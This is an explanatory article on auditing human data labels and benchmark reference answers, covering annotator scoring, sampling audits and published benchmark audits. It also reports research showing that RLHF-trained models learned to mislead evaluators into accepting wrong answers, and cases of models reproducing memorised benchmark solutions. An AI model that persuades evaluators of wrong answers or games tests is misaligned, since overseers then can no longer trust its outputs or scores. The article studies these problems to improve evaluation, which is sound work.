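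The score would fall to zero if the model's answers explained everything the two people had in common. For example, if each person matched the model 90% of the time and departed from it independently, they would agree with each other on 82% of questions, both on the same question and across the group. Nakamura and colleagues report agreement rates, which don't show how close current models are to this point.

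Even a partial fall makes the method harder to use. In the first example, an honest annotator whose true score is 0.12 needs about 200 questions to stand out from zero as clearly as one whose true score is 0.22 does with 73. Copiers could also benefit if the model's answers vary on the same questions that divide people. A copier's answers will then sometimes differ from the buyer's on questions where honest annotators' answers do too, which can earn the copier a small positive score.

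The method can also be unreliable on factual questions when the model is very accurate. Once the buyer has grouped questions by the model's answers, any remaining agreement between people may come mostly from shared mistakes. Two doctors who learned the same outdated dose would agree with each other but not with the model, and the method would reward them for agreeing. Zhang, Pang and colleagues therefore recommend the method only for subjective questions and for tasks where human experts are still the standard.

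### Using the scores

The company buying medical preferences from doctors in Spain can best use low scores to decide whom to check first. It could get answers to all its pairs from the chatbots doctors are most likely to use, score every doctor against each chatbot and keep each doctor's lowest score. It could then ask the doctors with the lowest scores to label new pairs on a video call. It should compare doctors who had similar pairs, because a doctor with unusually difficult pairs will agree less with everyone.

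A doctor with an unusual but sincere view may also score low, because scores are higher for shared judgement. Dismissing everyone near the bottom would remove minority opinions along with copied answers.

Copying from another person, by contrast, raises the score. If someone labels the same questions through two accounts and always gives the same answers, the accounts agree on 100% of shared questions. With the earlier figures, their answers to different questions match 58% of the time, so they score 1 − 0.58 = 0.42, nearly twice the score of two honest people. *Incentivizing the Workers for Truth Discovery in Crowdsourcing with Copiers* (2019) models this kind of copying by estimating which workers depend on which others. The company should therefore investigate pairs of doctors with suspiciously high agreement as well as individuals with low scores.

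It could also pay bonuses for high scores, which is what peer prediction was designed for, but doctors would then have a reason to coordinate. Paying for accuracy also becomes more expensive as the model's mistakes become rarer, according to *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If carefully checking one item takes $0.50 worth of an annotator's effort and the model is wrong on one item in ten, a bonus of $5 per corrected error covers the work. If the model is wrong on one item in 100, the bonus has to be $50. The paper proposes adding sentinel tasks so that the reward for effort no longer depends on how often the model is wrong.

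If the doctors also explain their choices, the company could try a version of the method extended to written answers. Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested it on reviews of 500 research papers, using GPT-4 to turn each review into 19 scores for qualities such as clarity and novelty. From each set of scores, they removed the part that pointed in the same direction as the scores of a model-written review, then compared the remaining parts across reviewers. This identified simulated cheaters better than comparing the full scores did. The theoretical guarantees don't cover this version, and human reviews of the same paper often differ widely, so it is only a first step.

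## Auditing whether human labels are correct

Identity checks, typing records and peer prediction can give a company good reason to think that doctors in Spain made their own choices. A doctor who works alone and carefully can still approve a dangerous dose, perhaps because the guidance has changed or checking the dose properly would take longer than the fee covers. The company has to check a sample of the labels to find out how often this happens.

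### The audit procedure

Suppose the company has 20,000 chatbot answers to medical questions, and a doctor has labeled each one yes or no for whether the recommended dose is safe. The company draws 500 answers at random from the finished dataset, after all filtering. Choosing answers that look suspicious would find more errors per hour of checking, but it wouldn't show how common errors are in the rest.

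Two specialists who had no part in the original work then label the 500 answers. They follow the same written instructions but have more time and can look things up. They don't see the original labels, because people who see a suggested label tend to accept it.

If both specialists match the original label, the company provisionally counts it as correct. If either one differs, the answer goes to a third specialist, who sees the competing labels in random order without knowing which is the original. This adjudicator records a verdict and a reason that someone else could check, such as a passage in a current prescribing guide. The possible verdicts should include "no single right answer", for cases such as a question that leaves out the patient's weight.

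Suppose at least one specialist disagrees with the original label on 70 of the 500 answers. The adjudicator decides that the original label was wrong on 40, that the specialist was wrong on 18, and that 12 have no single right answer. The error rate is 40 / 500, or 8%, and the company reports the 12 unclear answers separately. If it had skipped adjudication and counted every disagreement as an error, it would have reported 14%.

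The standard error is

√(0.08 × 0.92 / 500) = 0.012

which gives a 95% range of about 5.6% to 10.4%. This formula fails when the sample contains few errors or none, since it would then give a range of zero width. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n items is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% for 300 items gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If an audit of 300 items finds no errors, the error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. For n items with no errors, the upper limit is about 3 / n, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 items without an error. One error in 300 raises the limit from about 1% to about 1.6%.

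These ranges account only for chance variation in the sample. If the specialists miss one error in five, finding no errors in a sample of 300 shows only that the error rate is below about 1.25%. Specialists who learned from the same outdated textbook as the original doctors could miss far more. The adjudicator should therefore also look up the answer for some of the 430 items on which everyone agreed.

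An acceptable overall error rate can also hide a high error rate in one category. Suppose 25 of the 500 answers concern children, and 10 of the 40 errors are among them. The error rate is then 40% for children and 6% for adults. But with only 25 answers, the true rate for children could plausibly be from about 20% to 60%. A company that cares about children's doses should sample extra answers from that category, then weight the results by each category's share of the full dataset to calculate the overall rate.

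### What published audits found

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt and colleagues searched ten popular test sets with confident learning, which uses a classifier to flag doubtful labels, and had people check the flagged labels. They estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels in a test set were wrong. Correcting or removing these labels didn't change how models ranked on the benchmarks. That result is less reassuring now than in 2021, because a 3% error rate matters more when the best models are only a point or two apart.

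*Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) used human annotators from the start to review part of the academic test MMLU and record what was wrong with each faulty question. Where they could find a question's source, they checked the answer against it. Correcting the faults automatically proved difficult even with these notes. The paper didn't replace MMLU's answers with the ones the annotators suggested, which was sensible because suggested corrections need checking too.

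Very hard tests can have much higher error rates when their makers keep only questions that current models are marked wrong on. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong reference answer. If models can answer 80% of the 950 sound questions, 190 of those remain. Nearly all of the 50 faulty questions remain too, because a model that answers one correctly doesn't match the reference and is marked wrong. The error rate rises from 5% to about 21% (50 / 240).

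The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI selected the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) in this way. Reviewers also didn't have to verify a question's full rationale if that would take more than five minutes. In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI research agents, checked the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with one of its agents and outside experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.

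One disputed question asks how long a single-dose ampule of medicine stays usable after someone opens it in a sterile environment. The reference answer, which cites a US pharmacy standard, is one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the same standard as applying the one-hour limit to vials, and concluded that an ampule must be used immediately. FutureHouse also found a slide deck that could have caused the confusion. Because this objection gives a specific reason, a third person can check it against the standard, which they couldn't do if the experts had only voted on the answer.

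HLE's makers responded with their own review of a subset covering biology, chemistry and health. They found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers, or 25% if a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. They described 18% as typical of expert-level tests, since physicians often disagree about complex cases. This is a weak defence, because they had told reviewers that questions should have one objectively correct answer. A question on which experts reasonably disagree doesn't meet that requirement, even if its reference answer is defensible.

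According to Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam*, the makers later started HLE-Rolling, which they update regularly. They have also released HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes it as the result of cleaning and refining the original questions with help from research communities. Cleaning should have lowered the error rate, but only an audit of a random sample from the new set can show by how much.

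### Faulty tests in coding benchmarks

When an automatic check supplies the ground truth, auditors have to examine the check itself. SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to do this in advance. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three engineers per problem, and kept 500 that seemed fair.

For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI re-examined 138 of those 500 problems that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The review found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%), all of which had passed the 2024 review.

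The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the problems, was a test that required details missing from the description. One test imports a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features beyond those described. One description, for example, covers a single bug, while the tests check the fixes for three.

OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the overall rate of flawed problems would be 82 / 500, or 16.4%. The true rate is probably higher, because problems with tests that are too weak are easy to pass and would rarely have been audited.

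OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. Engineers judged 249 of them broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. A separate review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

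By then the best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some of the broken tasks have tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix. On others, a model may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered it from training. The faults can therefore raise scores as well as lower them.

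### Scoring models against a faulty reference set

Suppose a reference set of yes-or-no items is wrong on 8% of them, like the company's labels. A model that is right 97% of the time, and whose errors are independent of the reference's, matches the reference when both are right or both are wrong:

0.97 × 0.92 + 0.03 × 0.08 = 0.895

A model that repeats every one of the reference's errors matches it perfectly.

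| Model | Score against the reference | Actually right |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 92% | 100% |
| Right 97% of the time, independent errors | 89.5% | 97% |
| Repeats the reference's errors | 100% | 92% |

A developer choosing by score would pick the worst of the three models. More items with the same error rate wouldn't help, because they would only make these scores more precise.

If the errors really are independent, the developer can recover a model's true accuracy from its score and the reference's error rate, e:

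accuracy = (score − e) / (1 − 2e)

For the second model this gives (0.895 − 0.08) / 0.84, or 97%. For the third it gives 110%, which is impossible and shows that the model's errors are not independent of the reference's. The correction also magnifies uncertainty about e. The audit's range for e was 5.6% to 10.4%, so the second model's accuracy could be anything from 94% to almost 100%. When two models are close, relabelling the whole reference set is safer than adjusting the scores.

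The 40 errors found in the audit provide a more direct test for a leak. On those items, a model with 97% accuracy and independent errors would give the reference's wrong answer about once. If a model gives the reference's wrong answer on 30 of them, it may have trained on the reference labels or on labels from the same annotators. It may also have learned the same misconception from the same books as the annotators, so the result is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a leak.

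Coding models sometimes reproduce details peculiar to the reference solution. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. One required a parameter named "edit_only" that the description didn't specify, so an equally good fix without that parameter would have failed. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that the parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of the software.

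### Telling errors from disagreement

An adjudicator who has to choose one right label for every item will record some real disagreements as errors. Suppose ten people label two comments for toxicity, and each comment gets seven votes for toxic and three for safe. The three dissenters on the first comment didn't recognise a coded slur, and they all change their votes once someone explains it. The second comment is a crude joke between friends. Everyone understands the words, and nobody changes their mind. The dataset should label the first comment "toxic" and keep all ten votes for the second.

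The explanation has to contain a fact that the dissenters lacked. If they learn only how the majority voted, some will change their votes to fit in, which is why the TASTE study measured agreement between researchers from different discussion pairs.

Three labels per item are too few to identify which items are contested. If 90% of people would call a comment safe, three annotators will still split on it 27% of the time. If only 60% would, they will split 72% of the time, so a split is only weak evidence that opinion is divided. With ten annotators, at least three would vote each way about 7% of the time in the 90% case and 82% of the time in the 60% case. A company can save money by buying three labels for every item and seven more only where the first three split, but it will miss some contested items because the first three annotators agreed.

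It makes sense to keep every annotator's answer, rather than reduce them to one label, when the item asks what people prefer or how something seems to them, and when people who have the relevant facts still disagree after reviewing it. If a reference book or an experiment can settle the item, the company needs one answer to train on. It should still store the original answers, because it can't recover them from a majority label.

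The choice affects which models look good. Take a comment that 70% of people call toxic, one model that gives "toxic" a probability of 0.7 and another that gives it 1. Scored by average squared error, where lower is better, the models compare as follows:

| Scored against | Model that predicts 0.7 | Model that predicts 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The majority label | 0.09 | 0 |
| Each person's answer | 0.21 | 0.30 |

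The majority label rewards the model that ignores the minority, while the individual answers reward the model that describes the public accurately.

### When the model knows more than the annotator

If a doctor's label uses an outdated dose and a model gives the current one, the label marks the better answer as wrong. A developer who sees only the disagreement can't tell whether the label or the model is wrong, so someone has to check the evidence behind both answers.

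Many developers audit labels by reviewing the items on which a strong model disagrees with the reference labels. This finds errors efficiently, but it biases the results in the model's favour because errors the model shares are never reviewed. Suppose that, out of 1,000 yes-or-no items, the reference labels are wrong on 80 and the model is right on 900, with independent errors. The model and the labels disagree on 164 items, and reviewers find that the model was right on 72 of these and the labels on 92. The corrected labels still contain 8 errors, all of which the model also made. The model therefore scores 90.8% against the corrected labels, although its true accuracy is 90%.

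That distortion is small because the errors were independent. If a model repeats all the reference's errors, it never disagrees with the reference, so reviewing disagreements would correct nothing and the model would still score 100%. The developer should therefore also review a random sample of agreements, and use the reference's disagreements with several unrelated models to choose which other labels to check.

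A reviewer who knows less than the model can still help by checking evidence. For example, someone who couldn't have worked out a dose may be able to confirm that the cited guide gives that dose for a patient of that weight. This fails when the answer depends on a judgement with no source to check, or when the reviewer can't tell that a relevant source is missing.

### Answers that mislead the annotator

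Training can make a model's errors harder for people to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues used the usual imperfect reward to train models to answer questions and write programs. The models learned to exploit evaluators' weaknesses and persuade them that wrong answers were correct.

To test whether a better reward would prevent this, the researchers trained the models again, rewarding an answer only if it was correct and a program only if it passed every unit test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. In question answering, the reward did not encourage clear explanations, so the models' explanations were generally unconvincing and evaluators tended to mark the answers "unsure".

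Evaluators' approval was a poor measure of correctness because they accepted persuasive mistakes and hesitated over correct answers that were badly explained. Wen and colleagues conclude that training on true correctness has fewer side effects. This is possible only when someone already has the right answers or reliable tests, and the audits of coding benchmarks show that tests that look reliable are often faulty.

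Annotators' error rate can go out of date even if the annotators don't change. Suppose an audit finds that doctors wrongly approve 8% of one model's unsafe doses. If the developer trains the next model on those doctors' approvals, its unsafe answers may be the kind that doctors tend to accept, and the error rate could be much higher. The developer needs a new audit on the new model's answers, done by specialists who didn't supply the training labels and have time to look up every dose.

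### Reviewing labels with a model's help

Models can also help people find mistakes. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to write comments on problems in code. On model-written code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred CriticGPT's comments to human ones 63% of the time. Critic models also caught more bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review code.

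The critic models found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that annotators had rated "flawless". Most of those tasks didn't involve code, although the critics had been trained on code. A perfect rating from an annotator therefore doesn't guarantee that an item is free of errors, but this finding doesn't give an error rate. Estimating one would require checking a random sample of the "flawless" items.

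The critics sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a reviewer to change a correct label. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone but reported fewer nonexistent ones, so they improved the results mainly by rejecting false alarms.

By 2026, auditors were using models to check whole benchmarks. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems that experts wrote and vetted. In May, Epoch AI posted a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that people would check the flags. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the June update addressed errors in 42% of problems and left 338 problems in the dataset. The 42% probably includes lesser faults as well as fatal ones, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure how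 many errors the models missed.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro allows a closer comparison, because agents and engineers reviewed the same 286 flagged tasks. The agents could run the tests and inspect the surrounding code, while the engineers worked from the description, the tests and the reference solution. Five engineers reviewed each task. Each had to judge it before seeing the automated analysis, and disagreements went to further review.

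The engineers judged more tasks to be broken than the agents did. They differed most over tests that were too weak, which the engineers considered the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%. To notice a weak test, a reviewer has to think of a wrong solution that would pass it, and the engineers seem to have done that more often.

Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the first filter passed. If 5% of those were broken, there would be another 22 broken tasks. OpenAI could have estimated how many the filter missed by reviewing a random sample of 100, at about a third of the cost of its earlier review.

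### Keeping a reference set sound

A reference set loses its value if a model trains on it. OpenAI tested whether this had happened with SWE-bench Verified by having GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the reference fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems. Gemini did so for one problem when given only its ID. GPT-5 could see the solutions and might have revealed them, so a second model checked the strongest cases for hints.

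OpenAI advises anyone publishing a benchmark to protect the files with a password and to include a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that lets developers find the files and remove them from training data. Both measures rely on other people's cooperation, but a company with its own reference set can keep it private.

Besides holding the set back from training, the company shouldn't use its items as examples in a judge's prompt or an annotator's instructions, or to train a filter. It should use one part of the set to choose prompts and keep another part locked for the final measurement. Models with internet access also need to be checked for looking up the answers. In one coding benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs, an attempt scores zero if a scanner finds that the model did this.

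Repeated items show how consistent the annotators are. The company can give each doctor some of the same yes-or-no items again a few weeks later, mixed in with new ones. If a doctor is right with probability a each time and slips at random, the two answers match with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

If a doctor answers the same yes-or-no questions twice, with an independent 90% chance of being right each time, the two sets of answers would match about 82% of the time. A lower rate suggests carelessness, vague instructions or difficult items. A high rate doesn't show that the answers are correct, because a doctor who has learned the wrong dose will make the same mistake both times, and some doctors may remember their first answers. Repeating the same items every month also helps to separate changes in the annotators from changes in the data.

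Reference answers can also become wrong over time, as when a regulator revises a recommended dose. The company should set a date for rechecking each factual item, and recheck it sooner if several good models start giving a different answer. When Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, it corrected ambiguous and wrong questions, added new ones and removed the 600 it had already published. It also dropped questions that had become too easy, which left the test with 3,000 questions, down from 6,000, and warned that old and new scores are not comparable. Running a few older models on the new version shows how much of a change in scores comes from the revised questions.

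Removing easy items from a test raises the share of wrong reference answers, just as admitting only hard items does. Artificial Analysis uses a hard subset of CritPt v2, a 70-problem physics test, that omits the 30 problems seven leading models solved on every attempt. If three of the 70 had wrong reference answers, all three would almost certainly be among the remaining 40, and the error rate would rise from 4% to 7.5%. The items kept in a refresh therefore need auditing at least as much as the new ones.
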